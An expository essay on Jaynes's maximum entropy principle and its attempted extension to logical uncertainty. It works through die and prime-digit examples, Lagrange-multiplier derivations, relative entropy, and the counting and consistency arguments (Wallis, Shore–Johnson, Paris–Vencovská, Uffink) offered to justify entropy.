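# Maximum entropy and belief states that add no unjustified logical information

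## What it means for a belief state to add nothing

Many probability assignments usually fit what a person knows. The maximum entropy principle selects the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, on the grounds that choosing any other would mean assuming something the person has no reason to believe. The physicist Edwin Jaynes stated the principle in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), and physicists, engineers and statisticians soon adopted it. Some writers have since tried to extend it to mathematics, to determine what to believe about statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

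A person about to throw a die knows only that it has six faces, one of which will land uppermost. Another person has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime number, which is too little time to work it out. This second problem is adapted from a forum post, *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*. A prime that large must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because otherwise 2 or 5 would divide it. Standard probability theory allows a probability of 1/6 for each face of the die but rules out 1/4 for each of the four digits, even though both are natural answers and neither seems to claim more than the person knows.

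### Worlds, indifference and entropy

A belief state assigns a probability to every statement under consideration. These probabilities come from a distribution over worlds, which are possibilities of which exactly one is the case. The distribution spreads a total of 1 over the worlds, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. The die has six worlds, one for each face. If each has probability 1/6, then "the throw is even" has probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

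For a person who knows nothing beyond the list, the classical rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to worlds that the information does not distinguish. The rule follows from a premise in Jaynes's *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that two problems with the same information should get the same probabilities. He thought it psychologically impossible to quarrel with this premise. If we swap the labels 2 and 5 on the die, someone with no information that distinguishes those two faces has the same problem as before, so "2" must keep its old probability. But the 2 is now on the face that used to carry the 5, so the two faces must have had equal probabilities all along. The same argument works for every other pair.

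Partial information makes this harder. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, gives the example of an experiment with four possible outcomes, where the only thing known is that outcome 1 has probability 0.1. Indifference still works in this case, because nothing distinguishes the other three outcomes, so each gets a third of the remaining 0.9, or 0.3. But suppose a person knows only that a die's long-run average is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. High faces must now be more likely than low ones, and no two faces can be treated as equally likely, so indifference gives no answer. Picking the distribution that assumes the least then requires a way to compare non-uniform distributions.

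Entropy is such a measure. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced it in 1948 for the study of communication. For probabilities p over a finite list of worlds it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the worlds and the base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. The formula is easiest to read as an average. If a world with probability p turns out to be the real one, count the surprise as log₂(1/p) bits: 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, about 3.3 bits for a probability of 1/10, nothing for a probability of 1. Entropy is the surprise a person should expect, by their own probabilities.

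A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 produces a surprise of 0.15 bits nine times in ten and 3.3 bits once in ten, so its entropy, the average surprise, is about 0.47 bits. A coin that is certain to land heads has an entropy of 0. For any fixed number of worlds, the equal distribution has the greatest entropy, about 2.58 bits for the six faces of the die and exactly 2 bits for the four digits.

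This is why someone whose beliefs have low entropy is in effect claiming to know something. Someone who puts 0.9 on heads expects about half as much surprise as someone who puts 0.5 on it, and they need a reason to expect that, such as a thousand earlier tosses. If they know only that the coin has two sides, they have no justification for the 0.53 bits by which their entropy is lower. The same holds when evidence constrains the probabilities. In Williamson's example, the probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 fit the evidence just as well as 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but their entropy is 1.76 bits rather than 1.90. It is lower because they favour outcome 2, which the person has no reason to do.

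### The principle of 1957

Jaynes turned this comparison into a rule. In a passage from his 1957 paper, quoted by Williamson, the right distribution is the one "which has maximum entropy subject to whatever is known". Jaynes calls this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and using any other would mean arbitrarily assuming something one does not know. When nothing is known beyond the list of worlds, the rule gives each world equal probability, so the principle of indifference is a special case of it. Choosing entropy over other measures of spread requires a separate argument.

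The rule came out of physics. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library while he was a graduate student of statistical mechanics, the theory that derives heat and pressure from the behaviour of huge numbers of particles. Ludwig Boltzmann and Willard Gibbs had long used an expression of the same form for the entropy of a gas. Weaver (1949) had already reported, in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, John von Neumann's remark that Shannon's work goes back to Boltzmann, who had connected entropy with the number of alternatives still possible for a physical system once an observer has recorded everything visible on the large scale. Jaynes's contribution was to treat statistical mechanics as inference from partial information. He showed that its usual rules of calculation then follow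 from maximizing entropy, with no further physical argument.

Jaynes also accepted that adding nothing does not guarantee being right. By his account, the results are the best estimates the information allows "whether or not the results agree with experiment". If someone has secretly loaded the die towards six, a person with no hint of this should still give six a probability of 1/6, and will lose money by relying on it. In 1968 he said that the principle is most useful where observed frequencies fail to match its predictions. That seems right to me in at least one respect, because a mismatch shows that the stated information left out something that affected the observed frequencies.

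### Uncertainty that only reasoning could remove

Finding out how the die lands requires looking at it, whereas the last digit of the prime follows from the definition of a prime number. The person already knows that definition and lacks only the time to work out the digit. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) distinguish empirical uncertainty, which concerns unknown events in the physical world, from logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that reasoning alone could settle.

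It can be reasonable to assign probabilities to logical facts even though they aren't random. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) accepts that nothing about a prime is random, and gives the example of the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰. That digit is fixed, and mathematicians haven't even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi, yet nearly everyone would give each candidate a probability of about 1/10. Mathematicians do the same in their own work. Before any test of divisibility, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number around 10¹⁰⁰. Anyone who then notices that N is odd should double the estimate, even though they have only thought more about a number they already had. Such probabilities are also useful in practice. The robot gets no cookie unless it names a digit,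 so guessing among the four candidates does better than never guessing.

The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that weighing evidence for a hypothesis requires knowing how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence, and therefore what the hypothesis implies. A scientist whose theory yields predictions only after a month of computing is logically uncertain about the theory as well as empirically uncertain about the world. Even uncertainty about how the die lands would become logical given exact measurements of how it left the hand and a complete enough theory of its motion, because the outcome could then be calculated.

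### Why a coherent reasoner already knows the digit

Williamson sets three requirements on rational belief: it should obey the laws of probability, fit the evidence, and otherwise be spread as evenly as possible. Maximizing entropy meets the third requirement, but the problem with the prime already arises with the first.

A belief state that obeys those laws is coherent. Yuan gives a short version of them for statements in a formal language. A trivially true statement has probability 1, logically equivalent statements have equal probabilities, and P(X) = P(X and Y) + P(X and not Y) for any statements X and Y. The equation divides the cases where X holds according to whether Y does. It follows that a contradiction has probability 0.

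Let T be any theorem of arithmetic, and let A be the conjunction of the axioms its proof uses. Suppose the reasoner is certain of A.

1. Since T follows from A, "A and not T" is a contradiction, so P(A and not T) = 0.
2. Dividing A by whether T holds gives P(A and T) = P(A) − 0 = 1.
3. T is true whenever "A and T" is true, so P(T) is at least 1, and hence exactly 1.

This argument holds however long the proof is. The trillionth prime ends in 3, and a long but finite computation proves it, so a coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms gives 3 a probability of 1 and the other digits 0. Garrabrant and colleagues use the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical consequence of what one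 believes. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good.

There are six possible worlds for the die roll but only one for the last digit of the prime. Yuan makes this precise with a theorem he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman: the coherent belief states that give some axioms probability 1 correspond exactly to the probability distributions over the axioms' models, the mathematical structures in which all of the axioms hold. Every theorem is true in every model, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms can be unsure only of matters they leave open. The last digit of the trillionth prime is not such a matter, because no model of arithmetic contains a trillionth prime that ends in 7. Maximizing entropy doesn't create uncertainty about the digit, because the only distribution that satisfies the constraints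 assigns probability 1 to 3, so its entropy of 0 is the maximum.

A coherent reasoner also learns nothing from computation. To learn a statement, the reasoner conditions on it, which means discarding the worlds where it is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A theorem is true in every world, so conditioning on it changes no probability. This account therefore cannot describe the mathematician who doubles an estimate after noticing that a number is odd.

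Coherence is usually defended with an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own probabilities but together lose that person money however things turn out. Williamson states a theorem that beliefs are safe from Dutch books if and only if they are coherent. But this standard is too demanding for the person with ten seconds. If they give a probability of 1/4 that the prime ends in 3, they should be willing to take 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. A bookmaker who has computed that the prime ends in 3 buys the ticket, and the seller loses 75 cents in every possible world. The seller's fault, if it is one, is not having finished a calculation that nobody could finish in ten seconds. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the philosopher Ellery Eells saw that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks.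 Eells and Ian Hacking concluded that limited reasoners need a weaker standard.

The die example did not require a distinction between what the person had been told and everything that follows from it, but the prime example does. The axioms already determine the digit, so a probability of 1/4 leaves out information they contain. But relative to what the person has worked out, certainty that the digit is 3 adds 2 bits that none of their reasoning has supplied, which is as unjustified as certainty that the die will show a six. An honest belief state for this person would be consistent with every consequence they have drawn and leave the rest uncertain. It would have to spread probability over worlds in which the trillionth prime ends in 1, 7 or 9, but no such worlds exist. This leaves open what it would mean for a belief state to add no unjustified logical information.

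## Calculating the maximum entropy distribution

The calculation takes the same form whatever the worlds are, and it is easiest to follow on a die, where all of them are real possibilities. Suppose someone has thrown a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5. The task is to find the probability of each face on the next throw. Jaynes set this problem in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates it. Solving it takes four steps:

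1. List the worlds. Here they are the six faces, i = 1 to 6, with unknown probabilities p₁ to p₆.
2. Write the information as constraints. The probabilities must sum to 1, and the average they imply, Σ i pᵢ, must equal 4.5.
3. Among all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, find the one with the greatest entropy.
4. Check the result by putting it back into the constraints.

Step 2 requires information that Jaynes calls testable, meaning that we can determine whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "There is at least a 90 percent probability that the quantity exceeds 10" is testable. "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100" is not, even if Jones is a good judge, because nobody can tell which distributions it rules out. Step 2 also uses the average of past throws as a constraint on the distribution for the next throw. This is reasonable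 after thousands of throws but not after one or two, as Porta Mana (2009) demonstrates in *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*.

### The exponential form

At the maximum, no small transfer of probability that respects the constraints can raise the entropy. Moving a tiny amount ε from world j to world i changes the entropy by about ε ln(pⱼ/pᵢ), so the entropy rises when probability moves from a more probable world to a less probable one. (The natural logarithm, ln, keeps the derivatives simple and gives entropy in nats, each about 1.44 bits.) If the probabilities only have to sum to 1, any transfer is allowed, and the entropy stops rising only when all the probabilities are equal.

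For the die, transfers of probability must also preserve the average. One such transfer takes 2ε from face 3 and gives ε each to faces 2 and 4. At maximum entropy, neither this transfer nor its reverse can raise the entropy, so p₃² = p₂p₄. The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number.

The method of Lagrange multipliers reaches the general result in one go. Let each constraint require some quantity fₖ, with value fₖ(i) in world i, to have the average Fₖ. Multiply each constraint by an unknown number, its multiplier, and add it to the entropy:

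L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1) + Σₖ λₖ(Σᵢ pᵢ fₖ(i) − Fₖ).

The terms in brackets vanish wherever the constraints hold, so there L is simply the entropy. Setting its derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 + μ + Σₖ λₖ fₖ(i) = 0,

and therefore pᵢ = exp(μ − 1) × exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(i)). The first factor is the same for every world. Since the probabilities sum to 1, it must be 1/Z, where Z adds up the second factor over all worlds:

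pᵢ = (1/Z) exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(i)), with Z = Σⱼ exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(j)).

Each world has a weight, and dividing it by the sum of all the weights, Z, gives the world's probability. Physicists call Z the partition function. Z is also useful for finding the multipliers, because the derivative of ln Z with respect to λₖ is the average of fₖ. Setting each derivative equal to the required Fₖ gives one equation for each multiplier.

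The formula also covers constraints on the probability of a statement. If f is 1 in the worlds where the statement is true and 0 elsewhere, the average of f is the statement's probability. In Williamson's experiment, where outcome 1 has probability 0.1, f is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the other three. Those three have equal weights, so each has probability 0.3, which matches the earlier result from indifference. In general, two worlds can differ in probability only if they differ in some constrained quantity.

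Other choices of f give other familiar distributions. Foley and Scharfenaker (2024), in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, constrain the average squared error of a model's predictions. The exponent is then a negative multiple of the squared error, so the result is a normal distribution, or bell curve.

### Why there is only one answer

When the constraints fix averages, at most one distribution that satisfies them can have the greatest entropy. If two distributions both have an average of 4.5, so does any mixture of them, so the set of distributions that satisfy such constraints is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Because the curve −p ln p bends downwards, an equal mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their two entropies. If two distributions tied for the greatest entropy, their equal mixture would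 satisfy the constraints and have more entropy than either, which is a contradiction. The downward bend also guarantees that the point where the derivatives vanish is the global maximum.

Without convexity, the maximum entropy distribution may not be unique. If the report were that a die's average is either 2.5 or 4.5, the maximum entropy distributions for the two averages would be mirror images with the same entropy. An equal mixture of them would have higher entropy, but its average would be 3.5, which is inconsistent with the report.

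### The die that averages 4.5

There is one multiplier for the average. Writing x for its exponential, the weight of face i is xⁱ. The average is 4.5 when Σ (i − 4.5) xⁱ = 0, and after we divide by x and double everything this becomes

3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0.

The coefficients change sign only once, so the equation has a single positive solution. The left side is about −2.6 at x = 1.4 and 3.2 at x = 1.5, so the solution lies between them, near x = 1.449. The multiplier is ln 1.449, or about 0.371.

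| Face | Weight xⁱ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.449 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2.100 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 3.044 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 4.411 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 6.393 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 9.265 | 0.347 |

The weights add up to Z = 26.66, and dividing each weight by Z gives the probabilities in the last column. The distribution's mean is 4.5, apart from rounding. Its entropy is about 1.614 nats, compared with ln 6 = 1.792 for a fair die, so learning the average removed about 0.18 nats of uncertainty, or a quarter of a bit.

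Many other distributions also have a mean of 4.5. One puts half the probability on 4 and half on 5. Its entropy is only 0.693 nats, and anyone who held it would be certain, without justification, that a six cannot come up. In another, the probabilities rise linearly from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. Its entropy is 1.595 nats, only slightly below the maximum, but it makes a one less than half as likely as the maximum entropy distribution does, and nothing in the report supports that.

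Further information does not always change the distribution. In the table, the even faces have a total probability of 0.592. If a second informant reports exactly this figure, the new constraint gets a multiplier of 0 and the distribution stays the same. Jaynes points out that nobody needs to check beforehand whether pieces of information overlap, because redundant information drops out of the equations. If the pieces contradict each other, the equations have no solution, which he considers the right outcome because no distribution fits contradictory information.

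The spread of the maximum entropy distribution also indicates how far to trust a prediction based on it. In Jaynes's example, an impurity atom may occupy any of n sites in a row in a crystal. X-ray measurements give an average of 0.3 for cos(kx), where x is the atom's position and k is a constant, so the atom is somewhat more likely to be at sites where the cosine is positive. The multiplier is 0.63. Jaynes then estimates sin²(kx), which determines how readily the atom reflects a neutron, at 0.48, close to the 0.50 that equal probabilities would give. The standard deviation is 0.35, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83. A measured average of 0.95, which is more informative, would have given an estimate of 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

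### Information that only excludes worlds

The exponential formula never gives a world a probability of exactly 0, so if the information rules some worlds out, we remove them first and maximise entropy over the rest. If there is no other information, the only constraint left is that the probabilities sum to 1, and each of the m remaining worlds has probability 1/m.

The last digit of the trillionth prime is such a case. Eliminating the six impossible digits out of ten lowers the entropy from log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, to 2 bits. The probability of any statement is then the fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true.

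Ruling out a possible world can make independent claims dependent. Two claims A and B, each true or false, make four worlds. With no information, each world has probability 1/4, and A has probability 1/2. If we learn that at least one of the claims is true, we remove the world where both are false, and the remaining three worlds have probability 1/3 each. A and B now each have probability 2/3, while "A and B" has probability 1/3. The product of their separate probabilities is 4/9, so the claims are no longer independent, and learning that one is true lowers the probability of the other.

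### Separate probabilities and independence

Suppose instead that the information consists of the probability a of A and the probability b of B, both strictly between 0 and 1, with nothing about how the two are related. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the laws of probability allow the probability that both are true to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Maximising entropy gives the product ab, which is 0.3.

The proof takes the exponential form with one multiplier for A and one for B. Call their exponentials u and v. The world where both claims are true has weight uv, the world where only A is true has weight u, the world where only B is true has weight v, and the world where neither is true has weight 1. The normalising sum is

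Z = uv + u + v + 1 = (1 + u)(1 + v).

Adding up the two worlds where A is true gives

P(A) = (uv + u)/Z = u/(1 + u) = a,

and in the same way P(B) = v/(1 + v) = b. Then

P(A and B) = uv/Z = [u/(1 + u)] × [v/(1 + v)] = ab.

So A and B are independent, and for the figures above the entropy is 1.97 bits. Someone who assigned a probability of 0.4 to both claims being true together could satisfy the same two constraints, but the entropy would be only 1.85 bits, and they would need some reason to think that the claims tend to be true together.

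The argument works for any number of claims, because Z always splits into one factor per claim. Jaynes uses it to recover the standard model of repeated trials. If the only information about n trials is that the expected number of successes is np, the maximum entropy distribution gives each sequence with r successes the probability pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The independence of the trials, which textbooks usually assume, follows here from the absence of any information about correlations.

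This independence describes the reasoner's information, and the things themselves may not be independent, just as a die given equal probabilities may be secretly loaded. Independence is also the default in heuristic estimators, which are hypothetical algorithms for guessing mathematical quantities.

### Pairwise probabilities of three events

When the information does include correlations, the maximum entropy distribution is usually no longer a simple product. Take three alarms, A, B and C. Each goes off on 20 percent of days, and any two of them go off together on 10 percent. The three separate probabilities, the three pairwise ones and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 give seven equations for the probabilities of eight worlds, so one unknown is left undetermined. Let t be the probability that all three go off. Then each pair goes off without the third alarm with probability 0.1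 − t, each alarm goes off alone with probability t, and all stay silent with probability 0.7 − t. Any t from 0 to 0.1 fits the information.

The exponential form has a multiplier for each alarm and one for each pair, but none for the three together, because no constraint concerns the three together. In other words, there is no three-way interaction: the strength of the link between A and B is the same whether or not C goes off. We can measure that strength by the odds ratio, the odds of B when A goes off divided by the odds of B when A is silent. On days when C goes off, the ratio is t²/(0.1 − t)². On days when C is silent, it is (0.1 − t)(0.7 − t)/t². Setting the two equal gives

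t⁴ = (0.1 − t)³(0.7 − t).

The fourth powers cancel, which leaves the cubic t³ − 0.24t² + 0.022t − 0.0007 = 0. Its solution in the permitted range is about 0.068, which makes both odds ratios about 4.4. The separate probabilities alone would have given 0.2³ = 0.008. The pairwise information makes the triple alarm more than eight times as likely, although it does not directly specify anything about all three.

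A cubic has a general solution formula, but it looks nothing like the simple product of the independent case. More events add more unknowns and more equations to solve together. In general no closed formula exists, so people find the multipliers by repeated approximation. The number of worlds also grows quickly. With twenty events, the normalising sum runs over more than a million worlds.

The difficulty comes from the closed loop of pairs, A with B, B with C and C with A. If the information covered only the first two pairs, the weights would split into a factor for each pair, and A and C would be independent given the state of B. The triple alarm would then have probability P(A and B) × P(B and C)/P(B) = 0.05. Jaynes solves a longer chain of this kind, for messages in which the information fixes how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs. He writes that the multipliers are "no longer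 trivial" to find, but the problem has an exact solution. In long messages, the probability of each letter depends only on the letter just before it.

### Starting from unequal probabilities

So far the starting point has been a bare list of worlds. Often a person already has a distribution q, perhaps from earlier evidence, and then learns something new. Maximising entropy afresh would throw q away. The natural extension is to adopt the distribution p that satisfies the new constraints and departs least from q, where the relative entropy

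D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

measures the departure. D is 0 when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If q is equal over n worlds, D is log n minus the entropy of p, so making D as small as possible makes the entropy as large as possible. Maximum entropy is therefore the case of an equal starting point. The Lagrange calculation goes through as before, except that each weight now carries its starting probability as a factor: pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ exp(Σₖ λₖ fₖ(i)).

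Ordinary conditioning is a special case. Suppose the new information is that some event E, to which q gave a positive probability, is certain. Any p that fits must be 0 outside E. For each such p,

D(p, q) = D(p, q conditioned on E) + log(1/q(E)).

Inside E, the conditioned distribution is qᵢ/q(E), so replacing qᵢ with it changes every logarithm in the sum by the same amount, log(1/q(E)). Since that amount does not depend on p, the departure is smallest when the first term is 0, which happens only when p is q conditioned on E. The remaining term, log(1/q(E)), is the surprise of learning E.

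For the die that averages 4.5, suppose a witness reports that the next throw came up even. The probabilities of the even faces, 0.079, 0.165 and 0.347, keep their proportions and rise to 0.133, 0.280 and 0.587. The relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old one is 0.76 bits. If the report only raises the probability of an even result to 90 percent, minimising relative entropy rescales the even faces to a total of 0.9 and the odd faces to a total of 0.1, so a six gets 0.529. Philosophers call this rule Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey.

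Writers disagree about whether the entropy method or Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, is more basic. Caticha, in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy and Statistical Physics*, treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the entropy method. Foley and Scharfenaker take the opposite view. They start with a prior over possible frequency distributions that favours high entropy and respects the constraints, then update it on observations using Bayes' theorem.

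Part of the dispute over whether to maximize entropy or condition comes from the kind of information involved. In a 1979 passage quoted by Foley and Scharfenaker, Jaynes observes that a fixed expected value is not an event in the space of single throws, so one cannot condition on it there. The observed average of n throws is an event in the larger space of all sequences of n throws, so one can condition on it in that space. For large n, he says, both methods give the same distribution for a single throw. The choice between them therefore affects the numbers mainly when the data are few. It makes no difference when the information only excludes worlds, since conditioning a uniform distribution on the remaining worlds leaves it uniform over them.

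## Testing the claim that nothing has been added

One of the earlier distributions for the die that averages 4.5 has probabilities that rise in equal steps, and its entropy is only 0.018 nats below the maximum. Jaynes would object that anyone who holds this distribution is assuming something they don't know. But this objection relies on entropy being the right measure of how much someone assumes, and there are other measures. One is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smallest when probability is spread evenly. The equal-step distribution has the smallest sum of squares of all the distributions that average 4.5, so by that measure someone who holds it assumes the least.

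Defenders of entropy therefore need a reason to prefer it. They have argued from counting, from the consistency of inference methods, and from the losses a forecaster risks.

### Counting the ways to get a distribution

Graham Wallis suggested the simplest counting argument to Jaynes in 1962. It has four steps:

1. Divide the total probability of 1 into N equal grains, and set out one box for each world.
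2. Throw the grains at random, so that each grain is equally likely to land in any box.
3. Give each world the fraction of the grains that landed in its box. If the resulting distribution violates a constraint, throw all the grains again.
4. Find the distribution that is most likely to be the first one accepted.

Every particular way for the grains to fall is equally likely, so the most likely distribution is the one that can come about in the most ways. The number of ways to get n₁ grains in the first box, n₂ in the second and so on is

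W = N!/(n₁! n₂! … nₘ!).

With ten grains and the die that averages 4.5, two arrangements that give the right average can differ greatly in how many ways they can happen. Five grains in box 4 and five in box 5 can happen in 252 ways, while one grain in box 2, one in box 3, three in box 4, two in box 5 and three in box 6 can happen in 50,400 ways. For large n, ln n! is close to n ln n − n, so if W is the number of ways and N is the number of grains, ln W is close to N times the entropy of the fractions. As the grains become finer, the most likely accepted distribution therefore approaches the one with maximum entropy. The procedure does not assume entropy, which comes from the factorials used to count the ways.

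The same count applies to real throws. In *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1989), written in 1979, Jaynes considered all the sequences of N throws that satisfy a constraint and found that the observed frequencies in nearly all of them have an entropy just below the maximum. For the die that averages 4.5, the share of sequences whose entropy is more than δ below the maximum is approximately (1 + Nδ)e^(−Nδ) when N is large. With 1,000 throws, 95 percent of the sequences that average 4.5 have an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614 nats, and 99.99 percent have one between 1.602 and 1.614.

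The equal-step distribution, at 1.595 nats, is outside both ranges. *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell* gives a formula for comparing two sets of frequencies directly, in which the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially with N times the difference in entropy. For 1,000 throws of the die, about 70 million times as many sequences produce the maximum entropy frequencies as produce the equal-step ones. This concentration does not occur with few throws. Two throws can average 4.5 in only four ways (3 and 6, 4 and 5, and the same pairs in reverse), so ones and twos never appear. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (2011) proves how many throws are enough for a given degree of concentration.

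The mathematicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proved a version for populations. Landes (2015) illustrates it with medical data in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*. Suppose a doctor knows what percentage of patients have certain symptoms. In almost all populations of some large size that roughly match those percentages, the share of patients for whom any given statement is true is close to that statement's maximum entropy probability.

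### What equal weighting assumes

These arguments give equal weight to every sequence or every population. This again applies the principle of indifference, but to whole sequences instead of single throws. The formula in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell* also allows unequal starting probabilities, and the frequencies then concentrate where the relative entropy with respect to those probabilities is smallest. Counting therefore supports maximum entropy only for someone who already accepts equal starting probabilities.

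A person could instead average all the distributions that fit the information, weighting them equally. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic I*, calls this the centre of mass rule. For a three-faced die with an average of 2.5, it gives probabilities of 0.125, 0.250 and 0.625, while maximum entropy gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Landes objects that adding an unrelated claim can change the centre of mass rule's answers. Suppose we know only that the probability of A is at most 0.5. The average of the permitted values is 0.25. If we add a claim B about which we know nothing, there are four worlds instead of two, and the average rises to 0.3125. Maximum entropy gives A a probability of 0.5 in both cases. But this is the highest permitted value, and Landes lists it among the results that might make someone doubt the principle.

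Giving all sequences equal weight also rules out learning from experience. A comment on the forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* cites an example from Jaynes's textbook, a "poorly informed robot" that gives each sequence of N two-way outcomes a probability of 1/2ᴺ. Whatever results the robot sees, its probability for the next outcome remains 1/2. Similarly, someone who gives equal weight to all sequences of 1,000 die throws and then sees 999 sixes should still assign a probability of 1/6 to a six on the last throw.

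This seems to be the weakest point of the counting argument. If the reported average covers 1,000 throws, the concentration theorem supports the maximum entropy distribution for a throw picked at random from those 1,000, but it gives no reason to expect the same distribution on throw 1,001. Expecting that requires believing that later throws will resemble earlier ones, which someone who weights all sequences equally does not believe. The forum post *putting in the numbers* describes a case in which the maximum entropy frequencies would appear. Someone runs 1,000 experiments about which we know equally little, and stops if the average is very close to the required value. This is much like Wallis's procedure, but few real dice have such a history.

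Which sequences count as typical also depends on the constraints. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) considers a case where a second report adds that fours and fives each have probability 1/2. Sequences with those frequencies were a negligible fraction of the ones that average 4.5, but after the second report they are the only ones left. The frequencies then concentrate around the new maximum entropy distribution.

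### Conditions on a consistent method

John Shore and Rodney Johnson avoided counting altogether. In 1980 they asked what any method of getting from constraints to a distribution must be like if it is to give the same answer when someone solves the same problem in two ways. They set four conditions:

- **Uniqueness.** Each problem has only one answer.
- **Invariance.** Relabelling the worlds does not change the answer.
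- **Subset independence.** If the information concerns separate groups of worlds, such as the even and the odd faces, treating each group separately gives the same probabilities within it as treating them all together.
- **System independence.** If the information concerns separate systems, such as a die and a coin, solving a problem for each gives the same result as solving one problem for both.

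Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, add a fifth condition, that all worlds have equal probability when there is no information. They explain that under the first three conditions, the method must be equivalent to maximizing a sum Σ g(pᵢ), with the same function g for every world. System independence then determines g.

To see how, let the die show face i and the coin show side j, and suppose the information concerns each of them separately. At the maximum, the derivative of g has to equal the sum of a term from the constraints on the die and a term from the constraints on the coin:

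g′(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + bⱼ.

Shore and Johnson took system independence to mean that the joint probability must be the product of the separate ones, pᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ. So

g′(uᵢvⱼ) = aᵢ + bⱼ.

The function g′ must therefore turn products into sums, and the only continuous functions that do this are logarithms, apart from an added constant. Integrating gives g(p) = −p ln p, apart from constants that do not affect where the maximum lies, so the sum is the entropy.

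Paris and Vencovská reached the same result in 1990 from principles of common sense. In Landes's summary there are six:

- Names do not matter.
- Irrelevant information can be ignored, so a report about the weather should not change the probabilities for the die.
- Learning something one already believes changes nothing. The second informant's report about the even faces is an example.
- If the probability of a statement is known, information about the worlds where it is false does not affect the worlds where it is true.
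- If nothing in the information links two claims, given a third, they are independent given that third claim.
- A small change in the information changes the probabilities only slightly.

They proved that maximum entropy is the only rule that satisfies all six principles, provided that the permitted distributions form a nonempty, closed, convex set. Paris (1998) later argued in *Common sense and maximum entropy* that a single common-sense principle is enough in this narrow setting. Landes observes that such justifications are only as good as the common sense behind the principles. Most of the six are hard to object to, but the principle about unlinked claims is more demanding because it requires treating a lack of information about a link the same as information that there is no link.

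### Uffink's objection and the dispute over correlations

Jos Uffink attacked the corresponding step in Shore and Johnson's proof in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995). As Jizba and Korbel explain, Shore and Johnson's stated condition says only that separate and joint treatments of independent systems should agree. In the proof they assumed more, namely that the joint answer must be a product whenever the constraints contain no information about an interaction. Without this extra assumption, Uffink showed, their conditions allow a person to maximize

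U_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. The logarithm of U_q is the Rényi entropy of order q, after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, and Shannon's entropy is its limit as q approaches 1.

If two systems are independent, U_q for both together is the product of the values for each. A person who knows that the die and the coin are independent will therefore get the same probabilities from one joint problem as from two separate ones, whatever q is. For q = 2, maximizing U_q means minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities, and for the die that averages 4.5 this gives the equal-step distribution. So the weaker condition does not determine which of the two distributions is right.

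The choice of q makes a larger difference when the person does not know whether two claims are linked. Suppose they know only that A and B each have probability 0.8. The probability of "A and B" must then be between 0.6 and 0.8. Maximum entropy gives 0.64. The rule with q = 2 gives 0.6, which assigns probability 0 to both claims being false. The person would then be certain that at least one is true, although their information allows both to be false.

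The order-2 rule can also let irrelevant information change the answer. For the die that averages 4.5, the rule gives a one a probability of 0.024. If we also learn that a coin in another room lands heads 80 percent of the time, and solve the joint problem with q = 2, that probability rises to 0.044. With Shannon's entropy, it stays at 0.054. This is strong evidence against q = 2 as a way to avoid unjustified assumptions, but it rests on Paris and Vencovská's principle that irrelevant information can be ignored, which is stronger than Uffink's condition.

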